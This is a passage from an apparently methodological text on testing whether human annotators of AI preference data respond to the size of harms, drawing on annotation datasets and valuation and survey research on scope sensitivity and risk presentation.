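The solution is to write a pair of responses in which a harm opposes a benefit, so that the better response changes as the harm grows. Suppose the operator has just repaired the chlorine pump and asks whether to pay a laboratory $2,000 to test the water before reopening the supply. Response A says the test is unnecessary, while Response B says to pay for it and wait for the result. Assume that skipping the test gives each user a 1 in 10,000 chance of going to hospital, that the test would prevent this, and that the policy lead counts one admission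 as a $20,000 loss.

| People served | Expected admissions under A | Equivalent loss under A | Money saved by A | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0004 | $8 | $2,000 | A |
| 400 | 0.04 | $800 | $2,000 | A |
| 4,000 | 0.4 | $8,000 | $2,000 | B |
| 40,000 | 4 | $80,000 | $2,000 | B |

The better response changes at 1,000 people, where the expected loss equals the cost of the test. An annotator who ignores magnitude will choose the same response in all four versions and be wrong in two of them. The auditor can use this pair in a split-sample or a within-subject design, and measure sensitivity by how much the share of votes for B rises from the smallest supply to the largest.

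The benefit has to stay fixed while the harm grows. Suppose A had instead advised a lower chlorine dose, which would spare every user a bad taste but still put 1 in 10,000 in hospital. On the earlier target sheet, one admission counts as much as 1,000 people with bad-tasting water. With 400 users, the better taste is worth 0.4 admissions and the harm is 0.04. With 40,000 users, the figures are 40 and 4. The benefit is always ten times the harm, so A is always better and the correct label again stays the same. This pair can still test sensitivity to probability if the auditor varies the risk to each user instead, because B becomes the better response once that risk exceeds 1 in 1,000.

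Annotators will not all switch at the same point. Someone who thinks an admission is far worse than a loss of $20,000 will choose B for a supply much smaller than 1,000 because they view the trade-off differently, not because they failed to notice magnitude. The clearest test therefore uses versions with supplies far below and far above the switching point. If the developer wants annotators to switch at 1,000, the guidelines have to state the rate of exchange between admissions and dollars.

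Some annotators may choose B even for the household of four because they always prefer the cautious answer. Their labels look the same as those of annotators who never read the number. A short question about the reason for the choice can distinguish the two groups, which need different remedies. A clearer display of the number might help annotators who overlooked it, but those who always prefer caution need an instruction explaining that it has drawbacks too.

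A within-subject test shows how individual votes change. Suppose 100 annotators judge the versions for 4 and 40,000 people (invented figures again). Thirty-five switch from A to B, 5 switch from B to A, and 60 choose the same response both times, so the share choosing B rises by 30 percentage points. To test whether this could be chance, the auditor sets aside the 60 and calculates how often 40 people who switched in random directions would split as unevenly as 35 to 5. This would happen far less than one time in a thousand. The 60 still deserve attention, because they are the majority and the number of people differs between versions by a factor of 10,000.

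### How many annotators a test needs

A test with too few annotators will often miss real sensitivity, and the auditor may then diagnose blindness where there is none. For a split-sample test of mean ratings, the standard formula is

annotators per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and d is the smallest rise the auditor wants to detect. 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise of size d. With a standard deviation of 25 on a 0–100 scale, detecting a rise of 10 points takes 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 100 = 98 annotators per arm. Detecting a rise of 5 points takes 392 per arm, because halving the rise quadruples the number needed.

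In a within-subject test, each person serves as their own comparison, so differences between harsh and lenient annotators cancel out. The formula becomes

annotators = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² × (1 − ρ) / d²

where ρ is the correlation between one person's ratings of the two versions. If ρ is 0.6, detecting 5 points takes about 157 people.

| Design | Smallest rise detected | Annotators | Ratings |
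|---|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | 10 points | 196 (98 per arm) | 196 |
| Split-sample | 5 points | 784 (392 per arm) | 784 |
| Within-subject, ρ = 0.6 | 5 points | 157 | 314 |

The within-subject test needs fewer people, but how many fewer depends on the correlation between each annotator's ratings, which the auditor has to guess or estimate from a pilot. At a correlation of 0.2, the same test needs 314 people. It also answers a less demanding question, which is whether annotators notice magnitude when they can compare.

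In a mixed design, the split-sample comparison determines how many annotators are needed. With 157 annotators, 78 or 79 see each version first, and comparing their first answers can reliably detect only rises of about 11 points or more. With 196 annotators, the first answers can detect a rise of 10 points, and the within-subject comparison can detect one of about 4.5. An auditor who plans to detect a 4.5-point rise but reports a null result from the first answers as "no effect" has made an avoidable mistake.

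Switching pairs need a separate sample-size calculation because the outcome is a share of votes. Under the same assumptions, detecting a rise in votes for B from 30 to 50 per cent takes 91 annotators per arm, and a rise from 40 to 50 per cent takes 385. If annotators respond to the household and the town as differently as they should in the example, the shift will be larger than these and a much smaller test will detect it.

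These numbers apply to a single item. Ratings of one water supply, even from 784 annotators, cannot show how annotators would handle drug doses or financial advice, so a protocol audit needs many items. An audit can reuse annotators across items, as long as the analysis accounts for correlation between ratings by the same person.

### Evidence on annotators

The closest thing to such a test on real annotations is a consistency analysis by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026). In *Position*, they argue that many annotation responses do not express a genuine preference. They examined the existing datasets PRISM, in which people score AI responses in conversations, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100.

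In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found annotators who had scored an identical response to the same prompt more than once. One annotator gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers studied 44 cases with a gap of at least 15 points, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common such large gaps are.

The PluriHarms analysis comes closer to a within-subject design. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar prompts were in meaning and kept pairs that scored above 0.70. This gave seven pairs and 673 paired observations, each consisting of one annotator's ratings of both prompts in a pair. The researchers judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. In the other four, they judged one prompt more harmful, for example because it targeted younger children or asked for more graphic cruelty to an animal.

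For the pairs that were not equivalent, 7.9 per cent of the 392 observations went strongly in the wrong direction, meaning that the annotator rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Another 27.0 per cent were more than 15 points apart in the expected direction. In the remaining 65.1 per cent, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other. (This follows the definitions in the paper's appendix. The main text defines the categories differently, in a way that leaves some cases out.)

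That large middle group is weak evidence of magnitude blindness. The prompts about gaining children's trust already had mean ratings of 85.9 and 79.5, which left little room for a gap. Annotators could also reasonably think that grooming a child of 11 is almost as harmful as grooming one of 14. Nobody had set a target for how far apart the ratings should be, and none of the pairs varied a stated number of victims or probability, so the study tests whether annotators are consistent but doesn't directly test their sensitivity to scope.

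In one study, two supposedly equivalent requests asked how to override the safety systems of a nuclear reactor, but their mean ratings were 79.6 and 64.7. This gap of 14.9 points is more than twice the gap in three of the four pairs where the researchers expected a real difference in harm. Perhaps the two wordings were not equivalent, since "maximize reactor power output" sounds more like an ordinary engineering goal than "rapidly increase reactivity". Either way, a small change of phrasing can outweigh the effect of magnitude, so versions of a scope test item should differ in the number and in as little else as possible.

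An auditor can repeat items to measure how much ratings move when nothing has changed. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't remember their first answer. They calculate that 5 per cent repetition would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. If an annotator's ratings typically move by 12 points on exact repeats (an invented figure), an auditor can learn almost nothing about that person from a 10-point difference between two water supplies, though the same difference averaged over a hundred people may be informative.

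Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators with below-average inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The traits they examined, such as age, education and politics, were weak predictors of inconsistency. They acknowledge that they had only seven pairs, that the percentages depend on their thresholds, and that one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse. They also leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

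A more serious drawback for an auditor concerned with magnitude is that the measure behind this filter can favor annotators who ignore severity. It takes the variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, and divides it by the variance expected if the same person's prompts had been grouped at random. A low ratio counts as consistent. Two annotators might each rate five prompts about animal cruelty and five about privacy, with each set ranging from mild to severe. The first rates each set 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, in order of severity. The second gives 90 to everything about cruelty and 30 to everything about privacy. The first annotator's ratio is about 1, which the paper interprets as a sign of weak or absent preferences. The second annotator's ratio is 0, the best possible score, although this person ignored severity. A developer who applied such a filter before running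 a scope test could remove the annotators who respond to magnitude.

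## Presenting quantities so that annotators can use them

An annotator can read and remember that a water supply serves 40,000 people without knowing whether that is a large supply. Psychologists and survey researchers have tested whether stated ranges, pictures, analogies and preliminary questions make such numbers easier to judge. Their participants were students and survey respondents, so the advice for annotators below is an inference from other tasks.

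### Numbers that people can read but not judge

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries, but students who saw only one tended to offer more if it was the new-looking one. Everyone knows that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. According to Hsee, an attribute that people can't evaluate by itself has little influence until they have something to compare it with, so they judge a single option mainly by the attributes that are easy to evaluate.

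People can find a number hard to evaluate even when they understand it perfectly. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of a traveller who learns that a hotel room costs $50 a night in a country whose prices they don't know. The traveller knows what $50 is worth but not whether the room is cheap.

In the chlorine example, the friendly tone of the wrong answer is like the torn cover, because anyone can judge it at a glance. The number of people served, 40,000, is like the number of entries, because it is hard to judge without another number to compare it with. A pairwise comparison lets the annotator compare the tone of two responses, but it doesn't supply a second number of people, because both responses answer the same prompt.

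The most useful experiment for a designer tests how much people need to know before a number affects their ratings. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential to succeed in college from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). Each student saw one of four scores on an unfamiliar exam (a split-sample design). Some students learned nothing about how scores were distributed, some learned the average, and some learned the worst and best scores.

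| What students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst is 1,100 and the best is 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

The mean rating rose by 0.7 points from the lowest score to the highest among students who knew nothing about the distribution, and by 5.3 points among those who knew the range. Students who knew only the average mostly sorted the scores into good and bad, and their ratings hardly distinguished 1,100 from 1,200 or 1,300 from 1,400. If annotators behave the same way, those told only that the typical water supply serves 5,000 people would treat a supply serving 4 people and one serving 400 alike.

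Knowing the range can also change which option people prefer. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment in which 202 students priced CD players. One player held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003 per cent, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01 per cent. All the students learned that less distortion meant better sound. Those who saw only one player offered an average of $212 for the one with better sound and $256 for the one that held more discs. When the researchers also told them that most players' ratings fall between 0.002 and 0.012 per cent, the averages became $222 and $177. Students who saw both players preferred the one with better sound whether or not they knew the range. So the range led students who saw one player to favour the same player as students who saw both. A developer would want the same effect on annotators who see each prompt once.

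A drawback of stating a range is that whoever chooses it influences the answers. Students who learn that 1,100 is the worst possible score have more or less been told how to judge it. Hsee and colleagues also expect a given difference to matter more when the stated range is narrow, so a developer could make annotators look more sensitive to magnitude just by showing them a narrower range first.

Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, points out that the experiments leave open whether either side-by-side or separate judgement is reliable. An annotation project has a standard for choosing between presentations, because the developer has set out in a target sheet how labels should vary with magnitude. The better presentation for the project is the one that brings labels closer to that target, whether it resembles side-by-side or separate judgement.

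### Pictures and analogies for small risks

Small probabilities are especially hard to judge. In *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999), the proceedings of a US Environmental Protection Agency workshop, Alan Krupnick and his co-authors cite a survey by Hammitt and Graham. In that survey, 32 per cent of respondents did not know that 5 in 100,000 is smaller than 1 in 10,000. Respondents would pay only 23 per cent more for an air bag that cut their risk of death by 10 in 10,000 than for one that cut it by 5 in 10,000. Krupnick's team thought surveys could largely avoid trouble with fractions by using the same denominator throughout.

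The other paper, by Corso, Hammitt and Graham, describes two earlier attempts to make risks easier to grasp. Loomis and duVair showed people either a risk ladder, on which each rung stands for a higher risk, or a pie chart, and offered them risk reductions of 25, 50 or 75 per cent. Willingness to pay rose with the size of the reduction in both groups, but the effect was significant at the 5 per cent level for the pie chart and only at the 10 per cent level for the ladder. Since both groups had a visual aid, this comparison can't show whether people would have done worse without one.

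Hammitt and Graham gave some respondents a verbal analogy that expressed each risk as a number of minutes in a year, so that an annual risk of 20 in 100,000 became 105 minutes. In a split-sample test, these respondents were no more sensitive to the size of the risk reduction than those who did not read the analogies. In unpublished results, the analogies helped modestly in an adding-up test. Hsee's account suggests that the analogy did little because it replaces one number that is hard to judge with another. People know how long 105 minutes is, but hardly anyone has a feeling for what share of a year it makes up.

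Corso, Hammitt and Graham then tested visual aids against a group that had none. They recruited people across the United States by telephone, posted materials to them and completed 1,104 interviews. Respondents said whether they would buy a side-impact air bag at a given price, then again at a higher or lower price. The air bag would cut their annual risk of dying in a crash to 1.5 in 10,000, from 2.5 for some respondents and from 2.0 for others. The first reduction is twice as large as the second, so in theory people should pay nearly twice as much for it.

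One group saw a linear scale of risks and another saw a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up multiplies the risk by the same factor. Both scales marked the risk before and after buying the air bag, along with familiar risks such as death by lightning (2 in 10 million a year). They also described risks in terms of communities, with 1 in 10,000 shown as one person in every small town. A third group received a large sheet with 25,000 dots on it. The table shows the preliminary results from the EPA workshop, and its last column converts the ratios into scope elasticities.

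| Visual aid | Interviews | WTP for the larger reduction ÷ WTP for the smaller | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 277 | 1.10 | 0.14 |
| Linear scale | 288 | 1.37 | 0.46 |
| Logarithmic scale | 264 | 1.65 | 0.72 |
| 25,000 dots | 275 | 1.92 | 0.94 |

At this stage, sensitivity was statistically significant with the dots and the logarithmic scale but not with the linear scale. The final article, *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction* (Corso, Hammitt and Graham, 2001), reports significant sensitivity with all three aids and no significant sensitivity without one. Answers were consistent with proportionality for the dots and the logarithmic scale, but not for the linear scale.

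These results are encouraging, but they don't establish which aid is best. In the preliminary figures, the difference between the dots and no aid falls just short of significance at the 5 per cent level, and the difference between the dots and the linear scale could easily be due to chance. The two versions of the question also differed in the starting risk, so some respondents may have reacted to that and ignored the reduction.

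A later Swedish survey about cardiac arrest outside hospital had much less success with two aids, an array of dots and a community analogy. People did not offer more for a larger reduction in risk with either aid, and with the dots they offered less. Some evidence suggested that people's education affected how they understood the aids. A developer should therefore pilot any picture on the annotators who will use it, because an aid that worked in one survey can fail in another.

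Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, doubt that communication aids can solve the basic problem that tiny reductions in risk are too abstract. They cite a review of 405 studies on the value of reducing the risk of death, fewer than 20 per cent of which found that willingness to pay rose at all with the size of the reduction. They propose asking about larger risks, which people seem to understand and remember better. In one experiment they cite, people understood cancer risks of around 1 in 100 better than risks of 1 in 1,000, and still remembered them better three weeks later.

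This solution creates a new problem for economists, because large risk reductions are expensive enough that people's budgets distort their answers. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues offer a correction, which they tested on simulated data. Annotators don't pay for anything, so a developer can use larger numbers without the correction. An even simpler approach is to describe a whole population, so that a 1 in 10,000 risk of hospitalization for each of 40,000 users becomes 4 people in hospital. Krupnick's team objected to this in valuation surveys because respondents' answers would include what they would pay for other people's safety as well as their own. That objection doesn't apply to annotation, where the developer wants annotators to judge harm to other people.

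### Showing the whole range before the first answer

An annotator working through a queue gradually learns what sizes of harm to expect. Someone whose first item concerns a household may give it 60 out of 100 and then have only 40 points left for an item about a city. Someone who starts with the city won't have this problem. Valuation researchers use the term "stepwise disclosure" when people learn about each good only as they reach it, and "advance disclosure" when people see all the goods first.

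Bateman, Cameron and Tsoumas (2006), in *Investigating the Characteristics of Stated Preferences for Reducing the Impacts of Air Pollution*, describe an earlier study by Bateman and others that compared stepwise disclosure, where respondents learn of each option only when they reach it, with advance disclosure, where they learn of all the options first. Respondents valued a series of improvements to a lake in Norfolk, England, with each larger one including the smaller ones. Some started with the smallest improvement and others with the largest. The order significantly changed how sensitive people's answers were to scope under stepwise disclosure, but not under advance disclosure. In the stepwise version, people who started with the smallest improvement, unaware that larger ones would follow, gave higher values both to it and to the later ones.

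The 2006 study gives weaker support. The researchers interviewed 188 students about a scheme to protect people's health from vehicle emissions, another to protect plants from power station emissions, and both schemes together. Students who valued the plant scheme first gave it a median value of £47.50. Under stepwise disclosure, students who valued it second gave a median of £30, which is significantly lower. Students who valued it second but had seen all the schemes beforehand gave a median of £45.

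This fits the finding from the lake, but the last group had only 28 members and its answers did not differ significantly from those of either other group. No group with advance disclosure valued the plant scheme first, so the study could not directly test whether advance disclosure removes the effect of order. Overall, the type of disclosure had no significant effect at the 5 per cent level on the value of any scheme.

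Advance disclosure may do more to make answers consistent than to make them sensitive to magnitude. In all four groups that valued both the health scheme and the combined scheme, students offered significantly more for the combined scheme. But when Bateman and colleagues compared one group's value for the health scheme with a different group's value for the combined scheme, only 1 of 16 comparisons was significant. This is partly because the groups were small, most with about 40 members. Still, a developer who previews the range should run a split-sample test afterwards to check whether the preview worked.

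### Why asking about one person first may not help

People can also create their own comparison. In unit asking, which Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Unit Asking*, donors first say how much they would give to help one needy person and then how much to help the whole group. The method reliably raises donations. Simmons (2013), in *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations*, replicated an experiment about Christmas gifts for 20 children from poor families and found smaller increases (0.24 and 0.48 standard deviations in two attempts) than the original experiment had (0.88). Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues (2020), in a replication also titled *Unit Asking*, found that the method raised donations for children, animals and the environment.

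Unit asking raises donations for a group of 20, but that doesn't show that people would give more for 40 than for 20. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (Maier et al., 2023) tested this by varying the size of the group. It also tested a sequential version, in which the number of people to help rises step by step to the full group. Four donation studies with 2,045 participants found no evidence that people offered more for larger groups. Unit asking produced a single increase in donations whatever the size of the group. In a fifth study, which used contingent valuation instead of donations, people were sensitive to scope with every way of asking, so that sensitivity can't be attributed to unit asking.

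If annotators reacted in the same way, a preliminary question about one patient would raise all the harm ratings and leave the gap between small and large harms unchanged. The question could even lower some ratings. In *The potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity*, Moche, Erlandsson and colleagues (2023) asked people to imagine working for an aid organisation and to evaluate projects that would deliver medicine. Participants rated each project on sliders from 0 to 100 and named the highest acceptable cost. This task is closer to annotation than donating is, because participants judged help for other people without spending their own money.

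In the first two of three studies, participants who first rated a project for one person or a few people gave lower ratings to a different project for a larger group than participants who had not rated the smaller project. In the third study, the single person belonged to the larger group, and participants knew about the whole group from the start. This time, the preliminary question about one person raised the ratings for the group. This may be because participants knew the full size of the problem before their first answer, which would be another reason to disclose it in advance. Even then, a developer would have to check that larger groups get higher ratings, not just that ratings rise overall.

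### A fact panel for the chlorine example

These experiments give a developer reason to put the relevant quantities next to the prompt in a form that annotators can judge. A fact panel does this with four entries, one for each dimension on the target sheet. The panel below is for the version in which the operator of a water supply for 40,000 people asks for the safe chlorine limit. All the figures are invented, and no study cited here tested such a panel.

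| Fact | What annotators see | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | A dangerously wrong limit would harm about 400 people (plausible range 100 to 1,000) | The prompt gives the size of the supply, and a doctor estimates the share of users harmed |
| Likelihood | 1,000 in 10,000 operators who receive a wrong limit would use it (plausible range 200 to 3,000) | A water engineer |
| Severity | Hospital treatment | A doctor |
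| Reversibility | Patients recover within days | A doctor |

For a supply of 400, the first entry becomes about 4 people, with a range of 1 to 10, and the rest stays the same, as a scope test requires.

The panel describes what a wrong limit would do without identifying the response that contains one. If it included the sentence "Response A would put 400 people in hospital", annotators could choose B without reading either response. With the panel as written, they still have to find the error, and some may not know enough about water treatment to do so. They need a separate fact check, because no display of magnitude can help an annotator who believes the wrong limit is right.

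The first entry is a count of people because proportions can mislead. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one serving of ice cream valued 7 ounces in an overfilled cup more than 8 ounces in an underfilled one, apparently because they judged how full the cup was. Annotators might find "all 40 users" more alarming than "1 per cent of users", even when 1 per cent is 400 people.

The likelihood entry is written as "1,000 in 10,000" to follow the advice to keep one denominator. Annotators can then see without any arithmetic that an item with a chance of 1 in 10,000 is a thousand times less likely. "10 per cent" would be less clumsy, but annotators will see both large and tiny chances in the same project.

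A panel that lists only harms may push annotators towards the more cautious response. In the pair about the repaired pump, where waiting for a laboratory test costs $2,000, the panel should state that cost as prominently as the number of people at risk. Otherwise, the developer may see more votes for caution at every size of supply and mistake them for better judgement.

### The ladder and the preview

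Even with a panel, annotators may not know whether 400 people is a lot compared with the numbers in the project's other items. A ladder next to the first entry can show them. The ladder below is also only an illustration.

| People affected | A group of about this size |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | The population of a city |
| 10,000 | The population of a small town |
| 1,000 | The pupils of a large secondary school |
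| 100 | Four school classes |
| 10 | The passengers in a minibus |
| 1 | One person |

A marker on the ladder shows where the current item falls. The ladder has to be logarithmic to cover a range as wide as 1 to 100,000. If it is 20 centimetres tall, the marker for 4 people is about 2.4 centimetres above the bottom and the marker for 400 is about 10.4 centimetres above it. On a linear ladder of the same height, the marker for 400 would be less than a millimetre above zero, and annotators could not tell it apart from the marker for 4.

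A drawback of a logarithmic ladder is that equal steps look like equal amounts. An annotator might think that the step from 1,000 people to 10,000 adds no more harm than the step from 1 to 10, although it adds a thousand times as many people. Printing "ten times as many people" between the rungs may reduce this risk. Corso, Hammitt and Graham found that a logarithmic scale helped people distinguish two risk reductions that differed by a factor of two, but this is weak evidence of how people use a ladder that spans a factor of 100,000.

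The groups on the ladder are only meant to make the counts easier to picture, so they should not suggest how bad a harm is. A reference anchor, which is a described harm with a set value, serves a different purpose. Corso, Hammitt and Graham chose comparison risks that people had understood in pretests, and a developer can choose groups the same way, because "a large secondary school" may mean little to annotators in a country where schools are small.

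Before the first item, annotators see a preview of the whole range. For example, they might read that harms in the project affect between 1 and 100,000 people, that about half affect fewer than 10, and that severity ranges from a bad taste to death. Annotators need both ends of the range because, in the exam experiment, students who knew only the average did much worse at telling scores apart.

The preview should stay the same for every batch of work. An item that affects 400 people is 87 per cent of the way up a ladder from 1 to 1,000, but only 52 per cent of the way up a ladder from 1 to 100,000. If the developer adjusted the ladder to each batch, annotators might rate the same harm much higher in one week than in the next. The reward model would then learn from labels whose meaning had changed.

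In a split-sample test, both groups need the same preview, and it should not include the test item. Annotators who saw both chlorine supplies in the preview could compare them, which would make the test less independent.

### Who estimates the figures, and how sure they are

Many prompts don't say how many people a mistake would affect, so someone has to estimate it, and that estimate influences every annotator who sees the panel. The estimators should work from the prompt alone, before anyone writes or chooses the responses, so that they can't adjust the figures to favour a particular response. Having two specialists estimate independently costs more, but it shows how much the estimate depends on who makes it. If one water engineer estimates that 200 in 10,000 operators would use a wrong limit and another estimates 3,000, annotators should see that range instead of a single figure in the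 middle.

Few developers can afford a water engineer for every prompt. They could reserve full panels for subjects in which serious harm is plausible, such as medicine or public utilities, or have a language model draft the panels and ask specialists to check a sample. If a model also does some of the rating, it should not be the one that drafted the panels, because the same factual error could then affect both the panel and the label.

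When nobody can make a sensible estimate, the panel should say "unknown" and give the widest plausible range, because annotators might read a blank entry as "nobody affected". Very small expected numbers, such as the 0.04 admissions in the household of four, are hard to picture. It is clearer to say that four people would drink the water and that each has a 100 in 10,000 chance of needing hospital treatment.

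A range also doesn't show whether its central figure is the most likely number or the average. Suppose an error has a 90 per cent chance of putting 10 people in hospital and a 10 per cent chance of putting 1,000 there. The most likely number is 10, but the average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109. A specialist asked for a "best estimate" could reasonably give either. Annotators using the earlier target sheet judge responses by expected harm, so its panels should use 109 and mention the 10 per cent chance of 1,000. On the ladder, a bar from the low figure to the high one shows the uncertainty better than a single marker.

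### When annotators copy the panel

Annotators who only copy figures from a panel can look sensitive to magnitude. Krupnick's team suspected a similar problem in a bus safety survey, which told respondents they had £200 to spend on a trip and asked how much of it they would spend on a safer bus. The values looked reasonable, but the £200 may have suggested them.

The danger is greatest when the label uses the same units as the panel. If annotators must state how many hospital admissions would be equally bad, they can multiply 400 by 1,000 in 10,000 and write 40. For the smaller supply they would write 0.4. The scope elasticity is then exactly 1 and the protocol passes its test, but the labels contain only the specialists' estimates. If the doctor's figure is ten times too high, every label will be too. Annotators will also agree almost perfectly, so a check on agreement won't reveal the mistake.

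A developer who trusts the figures that much can do the multiplication without annotators. It makes more sense to ask annotators for judgements the panel doesn't contain, such as which response is wrong, whether a warning would stop the operator from using the figure, and whether the better response is worth its cost. For the same reason, the panel above leaves out the expected number of admissions.

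An auditor can check whether annotators are rating the stakes shown in the panel instead of the responses by including high-stakes items with correct responses. For example, a correct chlorine limit is harmless whether the water supply serves 400 people or 40,000. If the mean harm rating for the correct answer rises from 5 to 25 (invented figures) when the panel shows the larger population, annotators are reacting to the size of the town.

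The auditor can also plant a few errors. For example, the prompt might describe a supply that serves 400 people while the panel lists 4,000 who would be harmed by a wrong limit. Annotators who use the panel as evidence should notice the contradiction and report it, if the screen has a button for doing so. If only 15 out of 100 report it (again an invented figure), most of them are probably not checking the panel against the prompt. The developer should keep the labels from these items out of the training data.

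Another check is to ask a random group of annotators for an estimate before they see the panel, and then let them revise it. This takes longer, but the first estimate shows what annotators would have believed without help. If they guess 5 people for the small supply and 500 for the large one, they can already judge the difference and may not need the panel. If they guess 50 for both and then change their answers to exactly 4 and 400, their sensitivity comes entirely from the panel, and the labels are only as accurate as the doctor's estimate.

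## Reminders, guidelines and training about stakes

A fact panel can show annotators how many people a mistake would harm, but not how much weight to give that number relative to a friendly tone or money saved. Survey researchers have tried to steer answers with short reminders, while AI developers use written guidelines and training. Most experiments on reminders tested whether they lower willingness to pay, not whether they make answers depend on magnitude.

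### Reminders of budgets, substitutes and size

A budget reminder is meant to make people think of everything else they have to pay for. A substitute reminder points out that other forests or lakes will still be there, so that losing one seems less serious. Both should lower answers that are too high, and the NOAA panel recommended both.

Loomis, Gonzalez-Caban and Gregory (1994) tested the recommendation in *Do Reminders of Substitutes and Budget Constraints Influence Contingent Valuation Estimates?* They used two versions of a mail survey about reducing fire hazards in Oregon's old-growth forests, only one of which had the reminders, just before the willingness-to-pay (WTP) question. Mean WTP was identical, and the models fitted to the yes-or-no answers did not differ significantly. Respondents may have already thought about their budgets, or they may have skimmed the extra text. Since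 the versions differed only in the reminders, the experiment measured their effect on the level of WTP but not on its sensitivity to scope.

The bird questionnaire reminded people of their budgets, but their answers still barely varied with the number of birds. Every version included the reminder, so nobody knows how people would have answered without it.

A reminder repeats the size of the change just before people answer, so it should help only those who overlooked or forgot the number. In the air bag survey by Corso, Hammitt and Graham, respondents without a visual aid had the figures for both risks and still showed an elasticity of only 0.14. That experiment did not test repetition, but it suggests that many people need help judging a number more than they need to read it again.

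### Cheap talk

Before asking for an answer, some researchers warn respondents about a known bias, which is that people agree to pay more readily when no money will change hands. They call this warning "cheap talk", a term from game theory for messages between players that don't directly affect their payoffs.

Cummings and Osborne (1996) describe the original experiments in *Valuing Environmental Damages with Stated Preference Methods*, a report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Groups of people, many of them students, voted on whether everyone in the room should contribute $10 to a cause. In real votes, everyone paid if a majority voted yes. In hypothetical votes, nobody paid, but the researchers asked people to vote as if they would have to. Before some of the hypothetical votes, the group heard a script of about two pages, which took five minutes to read aloud. It described the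 bias, discussed possible reasons for it and asked people to vote as they would with real money.

| Cause | "Yes" in real votes | "Yes" in hypothetical votes | "Yes" in hypothetical votes after the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land conservation in Georgia | 25% | 43% | 27% |
| Water safety guides for households in Albuquerque | 30% | 46% | 35% |
| Rain forest in Costa Rica | 49% | 68% | 48% |
| A cycling and walking path in Atlanta | 24% | 22% | not tested |

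The script removed most of the gap wherever there was one. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Only 33 people heard the script about the rain forest, so the true share for that group could be anywhere from about 31 to 66 per cent. For two of the three causes, the script's effect on hypothetical votes was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The script also mentioned other causes and other uses for the money, so it combined a warning with reminders of budgets and substitutes.

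Cummings and Osborne did not try the script on the path, where hypothetical and real votes already agreed, so their experiments can't show whether a warning distorts answers that were right without it. This is a serious gap for annotation, where a developer would give everyone the same warning.

Taylor and Cummings (1999) popularized cheap talk with *Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods*, but later results were mixed. Penn and Hu (2019) combined 67 studies in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* and found that cheap talk lowered estimated values by about 20 per cent on average.

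Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, are not surprised that the results are erratic. They distinguish a "hard" script, in which researchers tell people that some respondents lie, from a "soft" one, in which they ask people to check that they could really afford the payment. After a hard script, a respondent might vote "no" because they conclude that the good is disappointing or that other people will dodge the payment. A soft script may make people answer more carefully, but it also tends to lower answers because it mentions only the cost and not the quality of the good. Carson and Groves complain that researchers tend to count anything that lowers WTP as a success.

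Lowering every answer by the same proportion does not improve sensitivity to scope. If cheap talk had cut the mean answers in the bird study by 20 per cent, they would have been $64 for 2,000 birds and $70.40 for 200,000. The ratio would still be 1.1 and the elasticity still 0.02. An annotation guideline with the sentence "annotators often underrate serious harms" could likewise shift all the harm ratings without helping annotators distinguish larger harms from smaller ones, so a developer has to test whether it improves that distinction.

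### What published guidelines ask for

Annotation guidelines serve as reminders, and some also specify what to do when two considerations conflict. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an early example, the labelling instructions for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. In most cases, labellers had to rank a more truthful and harmless output above a more helpful one. They could rank the more helpful output higher if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and if the task was not in a "high stakes domain", such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

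This guidance is far better than a bare reminder, because it sets out a trade-off and an exception. But it gives no examples to show what "much" and "slightly" mean, and it defines the stakes entirely by topic. Ouyang and colleagues also used this order of priorities only for their final evaluations; labellers producing the training data had to put helpfulness first.

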